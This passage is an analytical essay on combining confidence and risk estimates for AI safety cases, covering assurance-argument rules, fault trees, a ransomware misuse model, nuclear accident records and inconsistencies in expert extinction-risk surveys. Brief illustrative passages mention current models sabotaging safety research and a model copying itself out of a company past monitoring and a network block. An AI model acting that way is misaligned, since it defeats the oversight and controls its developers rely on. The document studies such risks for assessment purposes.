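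The two judgments concern different systems and periods. The reports rate models that already exist, while an estimate for the next decade includes every model any developer builds in that time. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year. The cumulative risk is then about 6% after six years and 12% after seven. Somebody who believed this could call today's risk low and still put the risk for the decade well above 10%.

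The two figures are connected in one way, because Anthropic's threat model includes current models making later catastrophes more likely, for instance by corrupting safety research. But this contribution can be small even when the overall risk is large. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of sabotage that would raise the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 15% added only 0.05 percentage points to the overall risk. Hubinger's two judgments would contradict each other only if he also believed that misaligned actions by today's models accounted for a large share of the extinction risk.

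## How do engineers combine the parts into a whole?

When engineers assess a complex system, they combine their confidence in each step of an argument to work out how strongly to believe its conclusion. Separately, they combine the frequencies and probabilities of events to work out how large a risk is. The two calculations are easy to confuse because both multiply and add probabilities, but 95% confidence that a reactor meets its safety target isn't an estimate of how often such reactors melt down.

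### Confidence in an argument

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how to assess a safety case using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing such cases. Assessors check that the argument is logically sound, then look for reasons it might fail, and only then attach probabilities. They estimate how probable each bottom-level claim is given its evidence, and apply a rule to carry these estimates up to the conclusion. A step in the argument may also depend on a condition, called a side-claim, such as the list of hazards being complete.

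Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules for a conclusion that rests on $n$ subclaims. The product rule multiplies the confidence $c_i$ in each of them:

$$c = c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_n$$

The sum-of-doubts rule works with doubt, which is one minus confidence, and says that doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the subclaims:

$$1 - c \le (1 - c_1) + (1 - c_2) + \cdots + (1 - c_n)$$

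If engineers have 90% confidence in each of three subclaims, the product rule gives 72.9% confidence in the whole argument, and the sum of doubts gives at least 70%. The product rule assumes that the subclaims are independent, but the sum of doubts does not, because it applies Boole's upper bound to the ways the argument can fail.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both rules to a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The claim is that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It rests on three subclaims: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection, and the system goes offline within one day of the case failing. There are also four side-claims, and each of the seven claims has its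 own probability.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues set confidence in the three subclaims, given their evidence, at 60%, 90% and 80%. After allowing for doubts about the side-claims, overall confidence was about 20% under the product rule and zero under the sum of doubts. They then calculated the confidence $p$ needed in each of the seven components, if all were equally certain, to reach 95% overall. Solving $p^7 = 0.95$ for the product rule or $7(1-p) = 0.05$ for the sum of doubts gives about 99.3%.

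Barrett and colleagues expect that level to be very hard to reach for claims about uncertain future events, and this was only a fragment of a case. With seventy components, each would need about 99.93%. Both rules also lower the result whenever someone adds an uncertain claim, so a developer who states assumptions that a competitor leaves out gets a lower figure, even though the argument is better.

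Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, partly for this reason. But they conclude that the product is exactly right for the cyber example, because its subclaims build on one another. The five-day limit starts at detection, so the relevant figure is the probability of a timely update given detection. Multiplying conditional probabilities like this doesn't require the subclaims to be independent. The low result reflects real doubt about the plan, which is more doubtful than any of its three steps because all of them have to succeed.

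### Several lines of argument for one claim

Combining arguments can increase confidence, however, when each one supports the whole claim by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of showing that a program contains no unreachable code, where testing provides 95% confidence and automated analysis of the code provides 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the claim remains in doubt only where both have failed, so engineers can multiply the 5% and 10% doubts. This leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence.

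The same three confidence figures can therefore support very different conclusions. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the subclaims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | Product | 61.2% |
| All needed, each building on the last | Product of conditional probabilities (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76.1% |
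| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, doubts fully overlap | Highest figure | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, doubts independent | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

An assessor who picks the wrong row can make a weak case look nearly certain. Choosing between the last two rows is especially hard because it depends on whether the lines of argument share a weakness. If two lines each give 49% confidence, multiplying the doubts gives a combined confidence of 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

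As an invented example, suppose behavioural tests and an inspection of a model's internals each give 90% confidence that the model is safe. If the two methods fail independently, combined confidence is 99%. Now suppose half of each method's 10% doubt comes from the same possible flaw, such as their reliance on one set of prompts that misses the dangerous behaviour. Combined confidence is then about 94.7%, and adding more methods that use those prompts cannot raise it above 95%.

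Assessors also have to allow for doubt about independence. In the testing example, Bloomfield and Rushby treat "these methods are diverse enough" as a side-claim. At 90% confidence in it, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, so adding a second line of evidence would have made the claim less credible. Multiplying this way counts no support for the claim if the side-claim is false, but testing would still support it. Including that support gives 90% of 99.5% plus 10% of 95%, or about 99%, so 89.5% is a safe lower bound but a misleading best estimate.

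For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, with a table of conditional probabilities for each. Their example concerns software tests that may derive from a faulty specification. With made-up inputs, software that passes the tests is 99.5% likely to be correct. But a faulty program would also pass 33% of the time, so most of that confidence existed before the tests.

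### Can anyone trust these calculations?

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study for NASA, examined twelve ways of calculating confidence. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the answers still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example they could replicate, and the third's example wasn't suited to the test.

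One technique estimates confidence that a system is safe partly from confidence that its list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 85% to 0.1%, the estimated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. That estimate is implausibly high, because someone with almost no confidence in the list would not be so sure that the system was safe.

Another technique accepted an argument about twenty-one hazards even though the evidence for one was very poor, because the good evidence for the others masked it. Graydon and Holloway then relabelled nineteen of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about its behaviour. Support for the safety claim dropped from 0.77 to 0.08, and the technique rejected the argument.

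The inventors of ten of the twelve techniques offered no empirical assessment. The evidence for the other two was an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts, who gave opinions on whether the technique would help. Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is no plausible justification for relying on any of these techniques when deciding whether to deploy a critical system. They would want evidence that, among other things, different assessors get similar results and high confidence goes with fewer accidents.

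Bloomfield and Rushby respond that their new method avoids these counterexamples. Assessors using Assurance 2.0 would reject an argument with a clearly inadequate hazard list as unsound before calculating anything. If the list is only doubtful, the method multiplies confidence in the other claims by confidence in the list, so 90% and 85% give 76.5% overall.

This is a good answer to the extreme cases, but it relies heavily on the earlier judgment about soundness, and the method still depends on choices that nobody has validated. Graydon and Holloway object that the average depends on how an analyst divides up the claims. Subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. Their own weighted rule offers a better reply, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten parts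 share the original subclaim's weight. The analyst then has to justify the weights, which are also matters of judgment.

Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to use the confidence numbers to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would help most, but to keep logical scrutiny as the main test. That use seems reasonable even if nobody can show that claims held with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten, though a deployment threshold based on the numbers would need that to be true.

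### Allowing for a flawed argument

Confidence in an argument affects the size of the risk because a catastrophe may be much more probable if the argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which calculates a risk of one in a billion has really calculated the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the law of total probability gives the full risk as

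$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose the argument in a safety case supports a risk estimate of 0.001%, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.00099% to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.05%. The total is about 0.051%, or fifty-one times the original estimate. About 98% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so reducing the 0.001% further would barely lower the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

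A second argument can lower the estimated risk much more, as long as it doesn't fail together with the first. The table uses an assumed risk of 0.001% if at least one argument is sound and 5% if both are flawed.

| Arguments | Chance that no argument is sound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One argument, 1% chance of a flaw | 1% | 0.051% |
| Two, with a 50% chance that the second fails if the first does | 0.5% | 0.026% |
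| Two independent arguments, 1% each | 0.01% | 0.0015% |

Ord and colleagues offer some evidence that a flaw rate of 1% isn't absurdly high. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny of the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a flaw in the safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. A safety analysis used an argument of about thirty steps to put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument treated Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Correcting this lowered the risk estimate further, so the flaw turned out not to matter.

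Ord and colleagues agree that extra uncertainty could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it. But if the argued risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so the correction is large for very low estimates and trivial for high ones.

Ord and colleagues concede that the risk given a flawed argument, here 5%, is the most difficult term to estimate. It is the risk someone would assign to the system if they could not use the argument, and estimating it usually takes a top-down judgment. When the argued risk is very low, the "bottom-up" total then depends mostly on this judgment and the estimated chance of a flaw. A flaw could also be anything from a misplaced decimal to a complete misunderstanding of the system, and these imply very different risks.

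Bloomfield and Rushby, citing guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, give a formula of the same form that combines confidence in an argument with a risk estimate. If Barrett and colleagues' developer reached 95% confidence in an argument for a 0.001% risk, and the risk without the argument was 5%, the total risk would be about 0.25%. So even 95% confidence, which requires 99.3% confidence in each of seven components, would leave the risk at about 250 times the argument's estimate.

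### From events to the size of a risk

Confidence calculations start from an argument, while risk models start from physical and human events. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that safety cases should use risk models as evidence, because safety cases don't aim to map every route to harm or to estimate how likely and severe that harm is.

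A fault tree works back from an unwanted event to its causes through AND gates, where all the causes below have to occur, and OR gates, where any one of them is enough. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it holds. Engineers often combine the two, using fault trees to estimate how likely each safeguard in the event tree is to fail. Neither diagram can include a cause that nobody thought of, and experiments suggest that people often fail to notice missing branches.

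Suppose a model tries to copy itself out of a company once every ten years, monitoring misses 10% of attempts, and a network block fails 5% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, both fail in 0.5% of attempts, and the model escapes about once in 2,000 years.

Now suppose that a single configuration error, present 2% of the time, disables both safeguards. Engineers call this a common cause. If the separate failure rates stay at 10% and 5%, measuring each safeguard alone would not reveal the change, but the safeguards now fail together in about 2.2% of attempts, and the model escapes about once in 450 years.

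A Bayesian network can represent the configuration error as a separate node, with arrows to both safeguards. Murray and colleagues use such networks in their method for AI risk, with a model's benchmark score as the shared cause. A more capable model may help an attacker with every step of an attack, so experts estimate each step for a given score. This accounts for the dependence that the score explains, but two steps may still be correlated for other reasons, such as the target's generally poor security.

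Murray and colleagues contrast their approach with a probabilistic risk assessment for AI that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025. That assessment multiplies the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that the misuse leads to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, each spanning orders of magnitude, whereas Murray and colleagues estimate every step in a sequence. The bands better reflect how little anyone knows, but they are too wide to show whether a safeguard has halved the risk.

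### A ransomware model from inputs to total

The most detailed application so far is Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which contains nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each one multiplies four factors:

$$\text{annual damage} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times \text{probability of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

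One model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. These groups lock a company's files, steal its data and demand a ransom, aiming for about $100,000 on average.

To count the groups, Murray and colleagues start from eight ransomware services with an estimated 700 affiliates, who carry out attacks using the services' software. They assume that about a third of these, or roughly 200, are groups of the right size. The final estimate for the scenario is much smaller, most likely 10, with a 90% range of 1 to 40.

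An attack succeeds only if every step does, and experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous one worked. Without AI, the attackers have a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges on the network, 65% of moving through it, 80% of deploying the ransomware, and about 30% of getting the victim to pay. Multiplying these gives about an 11% chance that all four steps succeed.

The calculation needs three more inputs, which are invented here. Suppose the attackers get through all the remaining steps 20% of the time, each group makes 50 attempts a year, and a successful attack does $500,000 of damage. Ten groups would then make 500 attempts a year, and about 11 would succeed, causing about $5.5 million of damage.

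This total is too low if the inputs are most likely values, because the uncertainty is lopsided. The number of groups could easily be thirty above its most likely value but can't be more than ten below it. For such quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely one. If 1 and 40 were hard limits, the mean would be 13.5 groups, or 35% more than the most likely value. If all four factors were similarly lopsided and independent, the mean damage would be more than three times the product of the most likely values. Murray and colleagues therefore draw random values from the full distributions and multiply those.

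They also draw all the values in a given run from the same expert, which keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 5 attacks with a 1% success rate and another expects 50 attacks with a 10% success rate. Their totals are 0.05 and 5 successful attacks, which average about 2.5. If an analyst averages the components before multiplying, the result is about 1.5. Averaging the experts first changes the result when the parts are multiplied, though not when they are added.

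The effects of AI also multiply. If AI increased the number of actors by 50%, attempts per actor by 20%, the success rate by 30% and damage per success by 10%, total damage would rise by a factor of about 2.6. To measure how much each increase contributes, Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the multipliers (1.5 for a 50% increase, for example), which add up. In this invented example, about 43% of the rise would come from additional actors and 28% from the higher success rate.

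For the ransomware model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI. Each expert made up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, so for the other models Murray and colleagues had an AI model play five different experts. On the ransomware model, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the AI's. Small disagreements about components can grow quickly when the components are multiplied. If three factors are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower.

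Seven of the nine models showed more risk with the AI systems available in late 2025 than without AI. The other two showed less, and Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the AI estimators giving narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the long upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The nine models also don't add up to the total cyber risk, because Murray and colleagues chose representative scenarios and removed near-duplicates.

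### Nuclear power as a test

Nuclear engineers have used fault and event trees since the 1970s to estimate core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of a reactor's operation that badly damage its fuel. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per year of operation. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis judged that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

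The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three widely known core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If we assume that accidents are independent and every reactor has the same risk, we can calculate how likely this record would be under different predicted accident rates.

| Predicted core damage frequency | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
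|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The observed rate is about one in 6,700, but because there have been only three accidents, the 95% range runs from about one in 2,300 to one in 32,000. The record is consistent with the US nuclear regulator's benchmark of one in 10,000. It is hard to reconcile with a worldwide average of one in 100,000, though studies of some individual plants have estimated figures that low or lower.

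In 2016, the physicist Suvrat Raju compared the industry's predictions with the accident record and concluded that the record rules them out with very high confidence, even allowing for differences in safety standards between periods and regions. Defenders of the predictions can reply that each study describes a particular plant. Chernobyl's reactor had a design that Western countries didn't use, operators everywhere made changes after Three Mile Island, and many studies left out earthquakes and floods. On this view, the predictions and the record cover different things, much like risk estimates that define catastrophe differently.

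Some of these points are fair, but an analyst who excludes each accident because of its special cause will always be left with a record that looks good. The omission of floods also matters. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out the backup power of several reactors, and three of them melted down. Counting reactors instead of events would raise the worldwide total from three to five and break the table's assumption of independence. In 2014, the economists Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque criticised standard statistical estimates of nuclear accident rates for making that assumption.

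A bottom-up model can identify the weakest safeguard even if its total risk estimate is several times too low. Touzet and colleagues credit such modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. They also find that regulation in all five sectors they studied, including nuclear power, combines probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet regardless of the calculated total.

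AI developers have far less data to check their totals against. Murray and colleagues note that data on harm from AI is scarce, although the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on that risk. To show with 95% confidence that a catastrophe has a probability below one in 10,000 per year, a developer would need about 30,000 independent system-years without one. Running 30,000 copies of the same model for a year would not count as independent, because the copies would all share the same flaws.

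## Do experts' estimates for separate causes add up to their overall estimate?

Nobody can check estimates of catastrophic AI risk against a record of past catastrophes, so most published figures come from asking people. One of the best tests of whether such estimates are consistent with each other is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Forecasters estimated the probability of human extinction from several individual causes and, separately, from any cause. Their views on AI are now mainly of historical interest, because they stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

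### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. The Institute's research director described four stages of forecasting in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

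The Institute set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. It couldn't reward forecasts about 2100 in the same way, so it paid people for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would say, and asked for their own long-run estimates without payment. The headline results are these unpaid estimates. Nobody was paid for making their estimates for separate causes consistent with their overall estimate, and someone who perfectly predicted inconsistent group answers would have scored well.

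In the questions, extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Everyone had to answer the main questions, which covered AI, nuclear weapons, non-anthropogenic causes (such as asteroids) and the total risk. The Institute asked for the total separately and didn't calculate it from the estimates for each cause.

### The superforecasters' totals

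Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the superforecasters' median answers. The sums and ratios in the last rows are calculated from those medians.

| Cause | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Pathogens | not asked | not asked | 0.012% | 1.8% |
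| Non-anthropogenic | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| Sum of the causes | 0.0015% | 0.041% | 0.47% | 7.98% |
| Total, asked separately | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 9.05% |
| Total divided by sum | 6.7 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Experts' estimates for separate causes of catastrophe nearly add up to their overall estimate. For extinction by 2100, the separate estimates add up to less than half of the overall estimate, and for extinction by the earlier dates, only about a seventh.

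The estimates aren't strictly incoherent, since the list of causes may be incomplete. Overlap between causes can't explain the gap, because it would only lower the total. The remaining possible explanations are unlisted causes, the separate treatment of pathogens, the use of medians, and individual experts whose own answers were inconsistent.

### Could unlisted causes fill the gap?

Taken literally, the medians leave a 0.53% risk of extinction by 2100 from causes that aren't in the table, which is more than the 0.38% for AI, the largest cause listed. By 2050, the remainder is about 0.26%, almost nine times the figure for AI. Some remainder is reasonable, since the table has no row for climate change or for technologies not yet invented. But it would be strange if the superforecasters thought that most of the risk, even over the next few decades, came from causes the organisers hadn't asked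 about.

The catastrophe figures make this reading even less plausible. They leave only about 1.07% for unlisted causes, so roughly half of all unlisted catastrophes would have to end in extinction, compared with 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and below 1% for pathogens. The reading could still hold if extinction happened too slowly to count as a catastrophe, for instance through a collapse in birth rates over several generations, but that would be hard to complete by 2100 and even harder by 2050.

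An explicit entry for causes not listed separately would have helped. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the following century at one in six. He gave AI one in ten and engineered pandemics one in thirty, but he also gave one in thirty to unforeseen human-made risks and one in fifty to other human-made ones. With his smaller entries for risks such as nuclear war and climate change, his list sums to about 19%, or about 18% if the risks are independent, compared with his overall estimate of 16.7%. That is a good fit for estimates Ord presents as rough, though he made them all himself and could see the whole list while filling it in.

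### The separate survey on pathogens

The Institute kept questions about extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because it worried that written discussion might produce dangerous information. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants instead answered these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. Of the 89 superforecasters, 73 completed the second survey, so the pathogen medians come from a slightly different group, which had never debated the question in its teams.

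This could matter because the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk from both natural and engineered pathogens were about ten times lower after the tournament than before. Someone who estimated total risk early on and later lowered only the pathogen figures would have ended up with too high a total.

However, the effect is too small to close the gap. Multiplying the final pathogen estimate by ten brings the sum of the four causes to about 0.58%. For the sum to reach 1%, the pathogen estimate would have to be 0.54%, or 45 times the published median. Pathogens matter more for catastrophe. Leaving them out would have reduced the sum to 6.2% and created a mismatch of almost three percentage points with the overall estimate.

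### How much is due to the medians?

As the earlier example with three experts showed, medians needn't add up even if every individual is coherent. This effect could be large in the tournament. Suppose 40 out of 100 forecasters put the probability of extinction from AI alone above 1%, and ten others put the probability of extinction from nuclear war or a pathogen above 1%. Half the forecasters then have totals above 1%, but the median for AI could still be 0.38%, and the median for nuclear war could be much lower.

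The effect depends on people disagreeing about which cause is most dangerous. If the forecasters ranked in the same order on every question, from least to most worried, the same person would give the median estimate each time, and the medians would add up as long as that person's own estimates did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that predictions about risk were highly correlated across topics, so people who were more worried about AI were usually also more worried about pathogens and nuclear weapons. This correlation should weaken the effect but not remove it.

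The individual forecasts are public, so we can compare medians with means. The next table converts each person's estimate for 2100 into a constant annual risk and pools superforecasters with experts. It excludes pathogens and the five to ten people per question who answered exactly zero.

| Annual extinction risk, 2023 to 2100 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 0.120% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.0013% | 0.021% |
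| Non-anthropogenic, without pathogens | 0.0001% | 0.008% |
| Sum of the causes | 0.014% | 0.149% |
| Total, asked separately | 0.029% | 0.165% |
| Sum as a share of the total | 50% | 90% |

The medians have the same gap as before, with the estimates for separate causes adding up to half of the overall estimate. The means almost add up, and pathogens could easily account for the missing tenth. Including the estimates of zero barely changes this. Differences in who answered each question can't explain the remaining gap either, since between 157 and 163 people answered each one.

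The means are weak evidence about a typical forecaster, so they don't establish that the mismatch was just an artefact of using medians. The highest estimate for AI was 3.19% per year, or about 92% by 2100, and that one person contributes roughly a sixth of the mean for AI. People with very high estimates usually have to be fairly coherent, because someone who gives AI 60% can't give a much higher total for all causes. A forecaster who gives AI 0.01% and the total 1% is off by a factor of a hundred but hardly affects the mean. The means therefore show that the most worried forecasters gave roughly consistent answers, but they are little evidence about the many people with low estimates.

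Greater disagreement among forecasters could explain why the gaps are larger for earlier dates. Superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI spread over more orders of magnitude for 2030 than for 2100, and the more people's answers differ, the further the medians for separate causes can be from adding up to the overall median. Another possible explanation is that people struggle to tell tiny probabilities apart and settle on a total like 0.01% because it already feels negligible.

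Two statistics would help to separate these explanations: the share of individuals whose total was lower than their estimate for at least one cause, and the typical ratio between a person's total and the sum of their estimates for the separate causes. The Institute reports neither in its summaries, but both could be calculated from the public data, at least for the causes in the main tournament.

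### The experts' figures

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. For each separate cause, the Institute reports the median estimate of specialists in that field. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the figures for nuclear experts, Williams gives those for biorisk experts, and Hadshar gives those for AI experts.

| Estimate by 2100 | Extinction | Catastrophe |
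|---|---|---|
| AI (AI experts) | 3% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons (nuclear experts) | 0.55% | 8% |
| Pathogens (biorisk experts) | 1.01% | 3.85% |
| Sum, with non-anthropogenic causes | 4.6% | 23.9% |
| Total (all experts) | 6% | 20% |

(The sum for catastrophe uses the superforecasters' 0.05% for non-anthropogenic causes. That number is too small to matter.)

The experts' total for extinction again exceeds the sum of their estimates for separate causes, though by much less than the superforecasters' total does. For catastrophe, the causes sum to more than the total, and treating them as independent lowers the combined estimate only to about 22%. Overlap between causes could explain the remaining excess, for example if many of the AI catastrophes the experts imagined involve nuclear weapons or pathogens.

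But in this comparison, each specialist group judged its own field, while all the experts judged the total. If people who work on a danger tend to rate it higher than their colleagues in other fields, adding up the specialists' answers will give a higher figure than a typical expert would accept. Anyone who builds a safety case by asking cyber specialists about cyber risk and biologists about pathogens will have the same problem, and won't be able to tell who is wrong from a mismatch with the panel's overall estimate.

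The groups were also small. About 30 experts answered the questions on AI, and seven biorisk experts completed the second pathogen survey, down from 14 in the first. With seven people, the median is the fourth-highest answer. If the biorisk experts' extinction estimate had been 0.1% instead of 1.01%, the sum of the causes would have been 3.7%.

### Pathways within a single cause

The tournament also lets us compare the overall risk from pathogens with the risks from the separate ways a pathogen might be released. Biorisk experts gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.8%. But the experts were not consistently more worried than the superforecasters about the individual release pathways.

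| Expected number of events by 2050 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escape, more than 1,000 deaths | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Bioweapon used by a state or another group, more than 1,000 deaths | 3.4 | 2 |
| Bioweapon used by a non-state group, more than 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.038 |
| Bioweapon used by a state, more than 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.15 |

The zeros are hard to reconcile with the 3%, because an engineered pathogen that kills 800 million people also kills more than 100,000. The median expert would have to believe that nearly all of the 3% comes after 2050, from a laboratory accident, or from another route the questions left out. Williams suggests that the experts may have had an omitted route in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. Her other explanation is that one or both groups weren't connecting their overall estimates with their estimates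 for specific pathways.

Her second explanation seems at least partly right. People who think of the most likely outcome will answer "zero" when asked how many rare disasters they expect, even if they would give a disaster a probability of several percent. An expected number should count that probability, so a 5% chance of one disaster would mean 0.05 events. The wording of the question can therefore create a contradiction that the experts would correct if somebody pointed it out.

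### Can accuracy decide between the parts and the total?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the tournament's short-run questions after they resolved, and found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. So we can't easily use short-run accuracy to decide whether to adjust the overall estimate or the estimates for separate causes. The report also found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but that result applies to single questions, not to sums of estimates.

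A good fit between the estimates for separate causes and the overall estimate is also little evidence that their level is right. The Institute also surveyed members of the public, who gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. It then showed them the probabilities of some known rare events and asked again. The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for the total. AI's share of the total hardly changed, from 40% to 50%, while both estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million. At least one pair of answers must therefore be wildly wrong, even though both pairs are coherent.

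Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the Institute hadn't tried a different question format with superforecasters or experts. Both groups probably have firmer views and more practice with small probabilities, so the format should affect their estimates less. But if a different format lowered their estimates for separate causes and their overall estimate by different amounts, the format alone could cause a mismatch.

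### Surveys of AI researchers

In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of 738 people who publish at leading AI conferences, a narrow risk got a higher median estimate than the broad risk that includes it. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median was 5%. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10%.

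Each question went to a different random group of roughly 150 people, so no individual gave contradictory answers. AI Impacts noted that the difference could be due to chance, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that it appeared again in the 2023 survey. That survey had 2,778 respondents, and each one who reached this part received one of three versions of the question.

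| Wording in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The difference appeared again in a much larger sample, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. However, the medians exaggerate its size. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them choose 10% or more. About 51% did for the question about control. If two in a hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10% and the main result might have disappeared. The means differ by a fifth, which is a more realistic measure of how much the wording mattered.

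Respondents gave a lower mean estimate when the question had a time limit than when it didn't, as they should. So they don't always give higher estimates to narrower questions. Naming a mechanism may raise their estimates even though adding a deadline doesn't.

Some respondents to the same survey were asked about both the long-run effects of human-level AI and the chance of human extinction or disempowerment. They first divided 100% among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". About 38% gave the worst category at least 10%. On the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%. The worst category seems to include those outcomes, so respondents should have given it a probability at least as high.

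Respondents could give some of these differing answers without contradicting themselves. For example, a respondent might imagine a humanity that has permanently lost control but lives well, and not count that as extremely bad. But having to divide 100% among five options probably also made people more careful than a standalone question would, since every percentage point they gave to extinction had to come from another option.

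### Every task, but not every job

The largest mismatch in these surveys concerns dates. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so the time employers need to adopt a technology shouldn't affect the answers.

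| Survey | Respondents | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

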